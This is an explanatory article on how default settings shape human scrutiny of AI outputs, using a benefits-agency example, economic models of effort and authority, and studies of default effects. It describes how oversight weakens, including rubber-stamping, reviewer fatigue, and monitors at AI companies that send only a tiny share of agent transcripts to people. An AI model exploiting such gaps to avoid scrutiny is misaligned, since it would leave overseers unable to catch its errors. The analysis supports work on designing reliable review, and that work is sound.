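# Default settings and human scrutiny of AI outputs

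## What a default is and where defaults enter the review of AI output

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. A phone keeps its factory ringtone until the owner picks another, and a subscription renews until the subscriber cancels. People keep a default more often than they would choose the same option if nothing were preselected, so whoever sets the default has some influence over the outcome without forbidding the other options.

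Human review of AI output means that a person checks what an AI system has produced, such as a draft letter or a score for a job applicant. It is one part of human oversight, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines as deliberate activity to mitigate the risks of using an AI system, by monitoring the system and intervening when something needs correcting. Some laws require such oversight, and many organisations rely on it even where the law does not require it. Any review arrangement has defaults, because somebody has to decide what happens when the reviewer is busy, is away or does not intervene.

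Suppose an AI system at a benefits agency reads claims and drafts 1,000 decisions a week, each granting or refusing a payment. Twenty of the drafts are wrong, but nobody knows which, and a caseworker's job is to find them.

### Where the default can sit

One default determines whether a review happens at all. The agency can send every draft to the caseworker unless someone switches review off, or it can send drafts out unreviewed unless someone asks for a check. Job applicants face the second arrangement when an employer uses software to sift applications. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, expects such employers to tell jobseekers that they can challenge a decision and request human review, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*. Where the sifting is fully automated, the software's result stands if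 the applicant does nothing.

Another default determines what happens to a draft if the caseworker does nothing with it. The agency may hold the draft until someone approves it, or the draft may take effect at the end of the day. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) describes a home medication app built with both kinds of default. One version recognised a pill but logged the dose only after the user confirmed it. Another logged the dose at once and offered an undo button. A fully automatic version offered neither confirmation nor undo. If the user is distracted, the confirming version leaves a gap in the record, and the undo version may leave a false entry. The 53 participants rated the fully automatic version lower on trust and autonomy, but the study measured opinions of the app, not how many wrong entries people caught. Holding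 a draft for approval also has a drawback, since the claimant has to wait longer for money needed for rent.

The remaining place for a default is the decision box itself, where an AI output can be pre-filled as the decision and stands unless the reviewer changes it. University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes a workflow in which a staff member sees an AI summary of a case with the options to approve, edit or refer, and the system may already have presented one action as the default. A milder version is advice that appears without being requested. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) gives the example of the AI summaries that search engines now show by default. These summaries don't enter a decision for readers, but readers see them before forming their own judgment.

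These settings are independent. The agency can hold every draft until the caseworker presses a button, so that doing nothing is safe, and still pre-fill the box with "refuse" before the caseworker opens the file.

### Who starts a review

Opt-out review takes place unless someone switches it off or skips it, while opt-in review takes place only if someone asks for it. Nobody involved may skip mandatory review, so a person always handles the draft, but this doesn't ensure that the person reads it well. Active choice removes the default, so the caseworker faces an empty box and must pick "grant" or "refuse" to go on. A standing setting is a rule that someone sets once and that decides later cases, such as "always approve renewals under £50". A single click on such a setting can end opt-out review for a whole class of drafts.

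Opt-in review varies a good deal with who or what requests it. An operator (here the caseworker or a supervisor) requests it only if they doubt the draft and have time to pursue that doubt. Software can also trigger the request. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on programs built around AI agents, describes both checkpoints that designers fix in advance and pauses that the coordinating software triggers when costs mount or behaviour looks unusual.

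When the person affected has to ask for a review, one advantage is that a claimant knows their own income better than any caseworker does. But the claimant may not know that software made the decision or that a procedure for objecting exists, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) adds that people may hold back because they fear that objecting will count against them. The errors found this way are also mostly ones that hurt the claimant. Suppose 12 of the 20 wrong drafts refuse money to people entitled to it, and the other 8 pay people who are not. Some of the 12 people refused money will object, but almost none of the 8 who were wrongly paid will report the error.

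### From wrong outputs to corrected ones

A wrong draft has to pass through several steps before anyone puts it right, and the steps multiply:

errors corrected = wrong outputs × share of them that reach a reviewer × detection rate × share of detected errors acted on

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs, among those reviewed, that the reviewer notices. The last factor is separate because a reviewer can notice that an output is wrong but lack the authority or means to change it. Gaube and colleagues make this distinction between monitoring and intervention.

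The second factor differs from coverage, the share of all outputs that reach a reviewer, unless the selection is random. If the caseworker reads 100 drafts picked at random, about 2 of the 20 wrong ones will be among them; if a decent warning system picks the 100, there might be 10. Selection can also leave reviewers with fewer wrong outputs than a random draw would. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes employers whose hiring managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-ranked candidates. Those managers were therefore unlikely to notice anyone the software had wrongly marked down, however many higher-ranked candidates they reviewed.

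*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates that less than 0.01% of the activity of AI agents working inside leading AI companies reaches dedicated human safety review. It reports that at Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50 of them. When people read so few, the value of their review depends almost entirely on whether the monitors pass along the right ones.

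More coverage is not free, because reviewers have a fixed number of hours. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on review capacity, writes the constraint as V × L ≤ C: the volume of outputs times the time each one needs must not exceed the time available. If a proper check takes six minutes, 1,000 drafts need 100 hours. A caseworker with 40 hours has a ratio C/(VL) of 0.4, and can either read 400 drafts properly or give all 1,000 less than two and a half minutes each. The default on whether review happens largely decides which. With invented rates, the arithmetic might run like this:

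| Arrangement | Wrong drafts that reach the caseworker | Detection rate | Share acted on | Errors corrected, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in, 400 read in full, picked at random | 40% | 70% | 90% | 5.0 |
| Opt-in, 400 read in full, picked with some skill | 60% | 70% | 90% | 7.6 |
| Opt-out, all 1,000 read quickly | 100% | 30% | 90% | 5.4 |
| Opt-out, all read quickly, drafts take effect by evening | 100% | 30% | 60% | 3.6 |

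So a default can raise one factor and lower another, and the product may barely change. Going from random checks on 400 drafts to quick checks on all of them helps only if the detection rate stays above 28%, which is 0.4 times 0.7. In the last row, the caseworker has the same doubts as in the row above, but some drafts go out before the caseworker writes up those doubts. Whether real detection rates fall this far when coverage rises is an empirical question.

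The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), notes that operators may decline to override a system because they fear the consequences, particularly if its recommendation later turns out to have been correct. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) gives a sense of the stakes by simulating error checks in the main US food-aid programme. The roles are partly reversed, since AI flags suspect cases and people correct them. In the base case, each step succeeds 80% of the time. When people looked only at flagged cases and corrected 60% of the real errors among them, 17 jurisdictions reached the target. When they corrected all of them, 21 did. Varying the AI's detection instead, from a lower rate to a perfect one, gave the same 17 and 21, so weak correction by people did about as much harm as weak detection by AI.

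The identity leaves out the harm a reviewer can do to correct outputs. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 experts to judge an AI system's scores for teaching videos, after secretly replacing some of the scores with wrong ones. The experts disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. As an illustration, at those rates the caseworker would catch about 9 wrong drafts and challenge about 98 good ones, each of which would become a new error if overturned.

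The same experiment shows why it matters which answer is pre-filled. After seeing the AI's scores, the experts revised only 21% of their ratings where the AI score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that people often recognise a problem without acting on it. But the experts had scored each video before seeing the AI's score, so their own score stood if they did nothing. Leaving it unchanged was a good response to a bad AI score. If the AI's score had been pre-filled instead, the same inaction would have left the planted errors in place.

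### How detection fails

Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without examining them closely enough to notice an error. The ICO uses the term for the hiring managers who let the scores of low-ranked candidates stand.

Scrutiny is the examination a reviewer gives an output, and effort decay is a fall in scrutiny as reviews accumulate. The caseworker may read Monday's first files closely and skim by Thursday. The rarity of errors probably makes this worse, since 49 of every 50 drafts have no error for the caseworker to find. The EDPS warns that vigilance declines over time when a system rarely fails in an obvious way. *Agent-Native Applications* similarly says that too-frequent approval requests can lower the quality of review.

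Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, or to stop looking for other evidence. If a claimant's file contains a payslip that contradicts the AI's draft, a caseworker with automation bias may read the payslip and side with the draft anyway, or may never open the payslip. Even someone who reads slowly and means well can make the first mistake, so it differs from rubber-stamping, and a rule that makes people spend longer on each file might do little to prevent it.

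### Measuring scrutiny

The figure organisations most often have is the approval rate, the share of reviewed outputs that the reviewer accepts. On its own, it doesn't show whether reviewers catch errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 drafts are wrong. A perfect caseworker rejects those 20 and approves 98% of the drafts. A caseworker who rejects 20 drafts at random also approves 98%, but catches an average of only 0.4 wrong drafts. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have been deferring to the system, or its recommendations may usually have been right.

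A 100% approval rate can be informative if someone has independently measured the machine's error rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write, defend and test software, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. This inference requires enough cases. At the caseworker's 2% error rate, there is a 36% chance that 50 drafts in a row contain no errors, so a careful reviewer could easily approve all 50. For 300 drafts, the chance is well under 1%. A low approval rate doesn't prove careful review either, since a reviewer can reject good drafts. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends reading actual cases alongside the numbers.

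Planted errors are the most direct measure. The agency slips drafts it knows are wrong into the queue and counts how many the caseworker catches. There are two precedents in the United States, according to Pistillo and colleagues. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the assessors already know. Pistillo and colleagues propose the same test for people who review AI agents at AI companies, where they found no published example. One weakness of the method is that the result depends heavily on how obvious the planted errors are. In the teaching-video experiment, experts caught 29% of scores that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. Reviewers who suspect a test also behave differently, which plausibly raises their catch rate. Small tests are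 imprecise, since a reviewer who catches half of all errors will usually catch anywhere from 6 to 14 in a test of 20.

Later reversals are decisions that an appeal, a court or an audit overturns after the reviewer has approved them. They reflect real errors, but they come late, and many errors are never reversed. Naito points out that institutions observe only the errors they detect. If the agency's count of errors found drops from eight a week to five, the drafts may have improved or the caseworker may have tired. A low number of appeals is also ambiguous, because many claimants never file one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests auditing a sample of the cases in which reviewer and machine agreed, which would at least include cases nobody has complained about.

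Reading time is mainly useful for showing that a reviewer did not check a file properly. Four seconds is too short to check ten pages, but a reviewer who has the file open for twenty minutes may be studying it carefully or talking on the phone.

Comments and edits can show what a reviewer thought about, although a caseworker can also make trivial edits, such as moving commas. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's audit guidance, asks organisations to log challenges and overrides along with the considerations behind them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes that reviewers document a reason when they agree as well as when they disagree. That seems sensible, because any errors a reviewer missed are in the outputs they approved.

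## What theory predicts about a reviewer's effort

Sending more drafts to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer still examines each one carefully. Theory can't settle how carefully real people do this, but it gives reasons to expect that a default will change their effort. Some are reasons to expect more effort, and others less.

### Why people keep a default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) describes three explanations for why people keep defaults. Ease means that keeping the preselected option takes less effort than changing it. Endorsement means that people take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. Endowment means that people treat the preselected option as the status quo, or as something they already have, and judge the alternatives as gains or losses relative to it. Losses usually weigh more than gains of the same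 size, so switching looks worse than it otherwise would.

The caseworker at the benefits agency will find it easier to accept a pre-filled answer than to change it. If the box already contains "refuse", accepting takes one click, while changing it may take a fresh calculation and a written reason. Ease does much less to encourage scrutiny under opt-out review, because the default only brings the draft to the caseworker's screen. Reading ten pages is still work, and approving the file is the easiest way to get rid of it.

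Endorsement can both raise and lower a reviewer's effort. A caseworker who receives every draft may infer that management thinks checking matters. If "refuse" is already entered in the file, the same caseworker may also infer that management thinks the answer is probably right. The strength of either inference depends on trust. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever had set them. A caseworker who suspects that the agency bought the AI to cut spending might read a pre-filled refusal more closely.

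Endowment makes "refuse" the starting point, so a caseworker may feel more responsible for wrongly changing it than for leaving a wrong refusal in place. But a reference point can also make people search harder. Chadd, Filiz-Ozbay and Ozbay (2025), in *Choosing to search*, asked people online to pick the most valuable of ten strings of symbols, which took some counting. One group had no default. Another group heard about a default payment, and each person was then randomly assigned to receive it or to search. In theory, the forgone payment gives people something to beat. Those who had to search found the best string 71.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% in the group without a default, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they missed the best string, they settled for better ones than the group without a default did. This extra motivation may not carry over to caseworkers,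 because they can always fall back on the pre-filled answer, whereas the payment was no longer available once the search began.

To see which explanation matters most, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two people rate 58 sets of results from earlier experiments for how strongly each default design triggered ease, endorsement and endowment. Defaults had larger effects where endorsement or endowment was stronger, but the ratings for ease made no detectable difference. The researchers urge caution about that null result because the ratings were rough and few of the experiments varied how hard it was to switch. Real institutions vary this a lot. Chile, for example, first let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box, then required a notarised statement. The null result therefore doesn't show that a one-click "approve" button is harmless.

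*Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, a Behavioral Scientist article by members of the same team, suggests that a default sways people more when they care less about the choice. This is a concern for routine review because a caseworker may not care much about the three-hundredth renewal of the week.

### When an output is worth examining

The three explanations give a direction but no quantities. A rough rule that weighs the benefits of checking against its burdens can supply some. Let p be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that a draft contains an error, and d the chance that examining the draft finds an error if there is one. L is the reviewer's own loss from passing a wrong draft, such as a reprimand or a bad conscience. k is the burden of disagreeing, such as paperwork or an argument with a supervisor, and c is the effort of examining the draft.

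A caseworker who approves without looking expects to lose pL. One who looks pays c for certain. If there is an error, the caseworker either finds it and pays k, or misses it and loses L after all. The expected cost of looking is therefore c + p[dk + (1 − d)L]. Comparing the two, looking is worthwhile only if

p·d·(L − k) > c

With invented values of d = 0.8, L = 100, k = 10 and c = 1, the left side is 72p, so the caseworker looks only if p is above about 1.4%. The agency's AI gets 2% of drafts wrong, which is just enough to make the caseworker look.

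If the supplier halves the AI's error rate to 1%, the expected benefit of looking falls to 0.72, which is less than the cost, so a caseworker who follows the rule stops looking. Before the improvement, a caseworker with enough hours to read every draft found 16 of the 20 wrong ones in every 1,000 and let 4 through. After it, all 10 wrong drafts get through. The AI would have to make fewer than 4 errors per 1,000 before the agency was better off than with the worse AI and an attentive caseworker. The review step is still there, and the approval rate has only risen from 98.4% to 100%.

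The caseworker's effort depends on the error rate they believe in, which may be wrong. If they stop looking for errors, they find none, so their own experience won't correct an estimate that is too low.

Different defaults change different terms of the rule. Opt-out review lowers c a little, because the file is already open, and it may raise p or L if the agency's insistence on review makes the caseworker think that errors are common or that someone will be held responsible for them. A pre-filled answer lowers p and raises k. If k rises from 10 to 50, the threshold rises to 2.5%, and the caseworker whose AI has a 2% error rate stops checking. If k reaches L, no error rate is high enough to justify checking, because the caseworker gains nothing by finding an error.

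The rule as written leaves out false alarms, which raise the threshold further. If the caseworker wrongly challenges 10% of good drafts (the experts' rate in the teaching-video experiment) and each false alarm means a loss of 10, checking is worthwhile only when more than about 2.7% of drafts are wrong.

Several recent papers contain rules similar to this one. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested one on an AI model that checked figures another AI had extracted from company statements. The instructions counted each lookup as a loss of 3 minutes and each missed error as a loss of 10 hours. A full check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, and caught every planted error, so it was worthwhile when the error rate exceeded 27/600, or 4.5%. The reviewing model checked more when told the error rate was higher, though not in the exact pattern the theory predicted. This is evidence that a system that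 does the arithmetic behaves roughly as the rule implies, but it doesn't show whether people do.

*AI-Augmented Research* (2026), a theoretical paper about readers of research written with AI, gives the reader a third choice besides trusting and verifying, which is to ignore the work. Verifying is then the best choice only in a middle range of reliability. If, on a common scale, the effort of checking is 1, the benefit of a correct paper is 10 and the harm from relying on a wrong one is 100, the reader should verify when the chance that the paper is right is between 10% and 99%. A caseworker can't ignore a claim, but can set a bad draft aside and decide from scratch. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person likewise either accepts the AI's answer or solves the problem alone. Even someone who could do better than the AI may accept its answer, because the improvement isn't worth the effort.

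L is the reviewer's loss, which can be much smaller than everyone else's. Suppose a wrong refusal costs the claimant and the agency 1,000 between them. For them, checking is worthwhile above an error rate of about 0.13%. At error rates between 0.13% and 1.4%, the agency would want a check that the caseworker has good reason to skip. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this gap more fully. In the model, a worker chooses whether to do a task by hand or give it to an AI, and how much effort to spend on checking, which has diminishing returns. Because the worker's gain from delegating is proportional to the share delegated, the best choice is almost always to delegate everything or nothing. A tiny difference in ability can therefore move a worker from doing everything by hand to delegating everything, in some cases without any checks. None of this requires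 bias or laziness. A better AI can also make some workers' results worse for the institution.

The agency could try to raise L with bonuses or penalties, but these would have to be larger as errors become rarer. With the other figures unchanged, the caseworker will keep looking only if L exceeds 72.5 at an error rate of 2%, 260 at 0.5%, and 1,260 at 0.1%. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call a problem of this kind the "human-AI contracting paradox". Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their finding that organisations may have to pay more to keep people vigilant as AI becomes more reliable.

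The simple rule's cut-off is surely too sharp for real offices. Many people read files because it is their job, and colleagues differ in what they fear and how fast they read, so average scrutiny would probably fall gradually. The predicted direction seems more reliable than the 1.4% figure.

### Opt-out and opt-in review compared

The rule gives a reason to expect more scrutiny per draft under opt-in review. If people request reviews mainly for doubtful drafts, the reviewer assumes a higher p when opening each one and has fewer to read. Whether this makes up for the lost coverage depends on how well people choose which drafts to send for review.

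Take the agency's 20 wrong drafts again, with invented rates. Under opt-out review, 90% of drafts reach the caseworker, who is hurried and notices 14% of the errors among them:

20 × 0.90 × 0.14 = 2.5 errors caught

Under opt-in review, only 10% of drafts reach the caseworker, who notices 60% of the errors in them. If these 100 drafts are a random selection, they contain 2 errors on average, and the caseworker catches 1.2. If they contain half of all errors, the caseworker catches 6. Opt-in review catches more errors than the alternative when the selected drafts contain more than 21% of all errors (0.90 × 0.14 ÷ 0.60).

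That standard is not demanding for a good warning system, but it may be for the people affected, since they will report almost none of the 8 overpayments. If 100 claimants ask for a review and only 4 of the 12 who were wrongly refused are among them, the tenth of cases chosen for review contains 20% of the errors, and opt-out review still does slightly better.

The 21% also depends heavily on the share of errors noticed under opt-out review. If the hurried caseworker noticed 30% of errors instead of 14%, the chosen tenth would have to contain 45% of all errors. If the caseworker noticed fewer than 7%, even a random tenth would catch more.

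There is some experimental evidence that people who choose to search do it better. In a third group in the experiment by Chadd and colleagues, participants could take the default payment or turn it down and search. Those who turned it down every time found the best string 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.6% for people randomly assigned to search. Under the model behind the experiment, this difference comes from self-selection, because people for whom searching takes more effort accept the payment and the others search. An agency can't get the same benefit by giving a reluctant caseworker an optional review button, but it might get some of it by letting caseworkers who are good at spotting errors volunteer for review. The gap of about 8 percentage points is also far smaller than the one between 14% and 60%, most of which would have to come from shorter queues and more suspicious files.

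### Authority on paper and authority in practice

Economists studied rubber-stamping in ordinary hierarchies long before AI systems drafted decisions. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows little about a proposal has formal authority over it but may lack real authority.

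In their model, a boss and a subordinate face at least three possible projects that look the same at the start. The boss and the subordinate can each put in effort for a chance to learn what every project is worth, and each learns either everything or nothing. The boss's favourite project is worth B to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how far their interests agree. The contract can't specify the right project in advance, and the subordinate doesn't respond to money. If the boss has learned what the projects are worth, she picks her own favourite. Otherwise, she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, since a project picked blindly might be a disaster.

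How hard the boss investigates depends on what she stands to gain:

(1 − αe)B = marginal cost of her effort

Here e is the chance that the subordinate is informed. In our case, the caseworker is the boss and the AI is the subordinate. If the AI always has a proposal (e = 1), and its proposals are worth 98% of the best decision on average (α = 0.98), the caseworker gains only 2% of B by investigating. The term 1 − αe plays the same role as p in the examination rule. Even if an employer gives the caseworker full power to overrule the AI, the AI's proposals may still determine most decisions.

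Rubber-stamping makes sense in this model partly because Aghion and Tirole assume that the subordinate's favourite project always has some value to the boss. If some proposals would harm her, she may do better to withhold approval until the subordinate produces evidence that rules out the harmful ones. This works only if she can verify the evidence. The caseworker would, in the same way, refuse to pass a draft that lacks, say, the payslip behind its income figure.

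Aghion and Tirole also show that a boss with more subordinates investigates each of them less. They argue that some overload is desirable, because a subordinate who expects less interference puts more effort into finding good projects. That benefit largely disappears when the subordinate is software, because an AI system doesn't draft more carefully when its reviewer is busy. An overloaded reviewer would scrutinize each draft less, and the agency would gain little in return.

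Urgency has a similar effect. In one version of the model, the boss starts investigating only once a proposal arrives, and the project earns nothing while she does. If α is high enough, she approves the proposal without checking. Suppose drafts are worth 98% of the right decision on average and a check takes about six minutes. Ignoring interest, holding the draft is worthwhile only if the decision will matter for more than about five hours. A benefits decision lasts for months, so a short delay is easy to justify on these figures, although the model leaves out the harm to a claimant who can't pay the rent in the meantime. For a reply that a customer needs within minutes, the same reasoning favours approving it unchecked.

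### Giving the final say to a person or an AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this model to an organisation with a human worker and an AI. The organisation gives one of them the final say, and the other can report what it has found. The AI finds the organisation's best option with probability E, without effort. The worker must make an effort to learn what every option is worth, succeeds with probability e, and would then choose a personal favourite. That favourite is worth b to the worker, and the organisation's best option is worth βb to the worker, where β is at most 1.

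If the worker has the final say, a worker who doesn't investigate falls back on the AI, which yields Eβb on average. The gain from investigating is therefore (1 − Eβ)b. If the AI has the final say, the worker's knowledge matters only when the AI has found nothing, so the gain is (1 − E)b. This second gain is never larger than the first, so a worker without the final say may, as Athey and colleagues put it, "fall asleep at the wheel" and put less effort into investigating.

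With a standard cost function (effort squared, divided by two) and b set to 1, these gains are also the worker's chances of finding the answer. For an AI with E = 0.9 and a worker with β = 0.5, the chance is 55% when the worker decides and 10% when the AI does. If the worker wants exactly what the organisation wants (β = 1), the chance is 10% either way. In this model, having the final say increases effort only when the worker wants something different from what the AI would choose. It doesn't increase the effort of a conscientious caseworker who shares the agency's aims, and a better AI reduces that caseworker's effort under both arrangements.

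An organisation can be worse off with a moderately good AI than with none. Suppose the AI has the final say and the worker's favourite option is worth 0.80B to the organisation, where B is the value of the best option. Under the formulas from Athey and colleagues, the organisation gets 0.80B without an AI and about 0.69B with an AI that succeeds 37.5% of the time. It gets 0.80B again only when the AI succeeds 75% of the time. The example generously assumes that the worker always finds the answer when working alone. Still, it explains why Athey and colleagues think an organisation might deliberately limit an AI's reliability. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) repeats this conclusion.

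The basic model fits review imperfectly because its AI either finds the best option or finds nothing. The worker may have to make up for a missing recommendation but never has to catch a wrong one. In an extension, the AI sometimes recommends a worse option. Workers with the final say then try harder, because falling back on the AI has become less attractive to them. Workers without the final say try no harder than before, since their findings still count only when the AI has no recommendation. This suggests that letting an AI's answer take effect regardless of what the reviewer finds is a poor way to get its mistakes noticed.

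### Fatigue and the cost of asking too often

In the examination rule, reading one draft has no effect on reading the next, but with effort decay it does. If tiredness cuts the chance of finding an error from 80% to 20%, the threshold in the earlier example rises from 1.4% to about 5.6%, even if checking takes no more time or effort than before.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who approves or blocks the actions of an AI coding agent. Software scores 125 actions for risk and passes those above a chosen score to the reviewer. The rest go ahead unreviewed. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a fixed capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer reaches that floor at the 65th review.

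| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the reviewer gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's model, sending every action to the reviewer is never the safest choice, because the lowest-risk actions use up attention that the reviewer needs for dangerous ones later in the queue. Turan presents this as a consequence of an assumed fatigue curve, which doesn't allow for rest, and the work involved no human reviewers. A reviewer who tired more slowly or took breaks might do best reviewing everything.

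The 64% to 72% shouldn't be taken as a target either. Turan filled the test set with hard cases, and about two-thirds of the actions count as dangerous. At the benefits agency only one draft in 50 is wrong, so with a decent risk score the agency should probably send a much smaller share to the caseworker. With a poor score, the case for leaving any drafts unreviewed would be weaker, because those drafts would contain nearly as many errors per hundred as the ones the caseworker reads.

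## Studies of defaults outside AI

For decades, researchers have studied defaults in choices such as whether to save for retirement or register as an organ donor. Their results are good evidence on whether people keep a default. Only a few experiments also measured how much people thought before keeping it, and those are the most relevant to how carefully people review AI outputs.

### How large the effects are

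A 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each set compared people who had to opt out of something with people who had to opt in. Making an option the default raised its uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (d = 0.68). For yes-or-no choices, the increase was about 27 percentage points.

The results vary a great deal. Of the 58 studies, 46 showed a clear increase, 10 showed no clear effect and 2 showed a clear decrease. About 98% of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and probably smaller ones on environmental choices. Most of the variation remains unexplained, so an agency that moves from opt-in to opt-out review can't count on a 27-point increase.

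A wider dispute began in 2022 over nudges, which change how options are presented without removing any of them. Defaults are one kind of nudge. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled more than 200 studies with over two million participants and put the average effect at 0.43. But researchers are more likely to publish a nudge that worked than one that failed, and this publication bias inflates the average of published results. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) estimated that correcting for the bias lowers the average to 0.04. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) applied three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

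Neither letter shows that defaults are ineffective. Szaszi and colleagues name defaults as one of the few exceptions to their scepticism. Maier and colleagues found the evidence inconclusive for the group of nudges that includes defaults, with a corrected average effect of 0.12 and a plausible range from 0 to 0.43.

According to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), the near-zero averages also depend on the correction models' assumption that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. Since 91% of the estimates are positive, a model centred near zero can fit them only if many negative results went unpublished. Those results may exist, but the data would look much the same if most nudges did little, some did a lot and few backfired. Even in the corrected models, nudges with a positive true effect average 0.26 in one and 0.44 in another.

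Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, object to averaging these effects at all. The largest "food nudge" in the data came from a cafeteria that increased its pasta portions by half, after which customers ate more pasta. An average that includes this and text messages about bedtime is no guide to the effect of a review button. Simonsohn and colleagues also suspect that research on defaults may have the opposite bias, because few researchers want to run another study of an effect everyone expects. The check by Jachimowicz and colleagues fits this suspicion. It suggested that eight results were missing, and filling them in raised the average to 0.80. Jachimowicz and colleagues advise caution, because such tests can mislead when results differ so much.

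The figure of 0.68 is therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt about the direction of the effect. Pension and insurance records show an effect in the same direction, and they usually cover far more people than a laboratory study.

### How long the effects last

Automatic enrolment puts employees into a savings plan unless they opt out. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salaries. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as adding 50% to employees' savings contributions. The researchers attributed this largely to people's preference for the present over the future and to the mental effort of thinking through different savings scenarios.

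The gains from a default can shrink over time. Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, used data from over 100 US retirement plans and a UK survey panel. Automatic enrolment raised participation and contributions after 12 months, as earlier studies had found, but by 36 months the average increase in savings was modest, partly because employees who weren't enrolled automatically began to sign up on their own. Review of AI outputs may not follow this pattern, because workers who put off joining a pension plan still want a pension, while a caseworker with opt-in review has no similar reason to request more checks as the months pass.

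Even a lasting change in enrolment may have little effect on how much people eventually save. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) examined nine natural experiments in US workplace retirement plans, taking into account that employees often change jobs and withdraw much of their balance when they leave. Automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only 0.6% of income. Similarly, a wrong draft can appear on a caseworker's screen and still go uncorrected.

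In *Opt-in or Opt-out?*, Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter (2026) studied a German reform that changed the pension default for people in "mini-jobs", which paid at most €400 a month before 2013 and €450 after. Until the end of 2012, these workers had to opt in to the public pension scheme. From January 2013, new hires were enrolled unless they handed in a one-page form. Contributing cost about 4% of pay and usually increased the eventual pension only slightly, so new hires had little reason to keep the default.

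The new default raised enrolment in the first month of a job by 23 percentage points, from about 6%. That increase is close to the average in the 2019 meta-analysis, but roughly 70% of workers still remained outside the scheme, and most of them had opted out immediately. After 12 months in a job, the difference was 16 points. It shrank mainly because the later comparison included only people who had stayed in their jobs, and they were more likely to enrol under the old rule too. Among workers the researchers could observe under both rules, 17% kept the default each time and 63% never enrolled.

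The effect was larger for workers with more to gain, such as those close to qualifying for early retirement, and almost twice as large among the workers, about a quarter, who were wrong about whether they were enrolled. Bucher-Koenen and colleagues conclude that defaults are weaker when opting out is easy, but they base this on a comparison with other pension systems, because every worker in the study faced the same simple form. If switching off review takes one click and reviewers see no benefit in reviewing, the German result suggests that many will switch it off on the first day, and a fair number of those who leave it on may not know it is on.

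*The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* (Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues, 2021) found a very different result in Medicare Part D, the US government's drug insurance for older people. It studied low-income members whose default plan changed from one year to the next, and about 96% of them followed the new default. Chance determined which plan people got, so some got plans that covered their medicines well and others didn't. People with a badly matched plan were hardly more likely to choose another, and the amount of medicine they took fell sharply compared with people whose plan suited them. The few active choices were largely random, since about two-thirds of the variation came from temporary changes in the same person's attention.

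People do sometimes leave a bad default. *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* (2023) examines an employer that enrolled new staff at 12% of income, although it added money only to contributions above that rate. After a year, 25% of employees were still at the default, compared with about half in plans with lower defaults. The difference from drug plans might be that a 12% deduction shows up on every payslip, whereas people have to compare lists of covered medicines to spot a better drug plan.

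A pre-filled answer at the benefits agency looks more like the drug plan. Caseworkers have to study the file to find out that "refuse" is wrong, and unlike the Medicare members, they don't suffer from their own mistakes. The agency shouldn't expect worse drafts to make caseworkers read more closely unless the errors are easy to see.

### When a good default stops people looking

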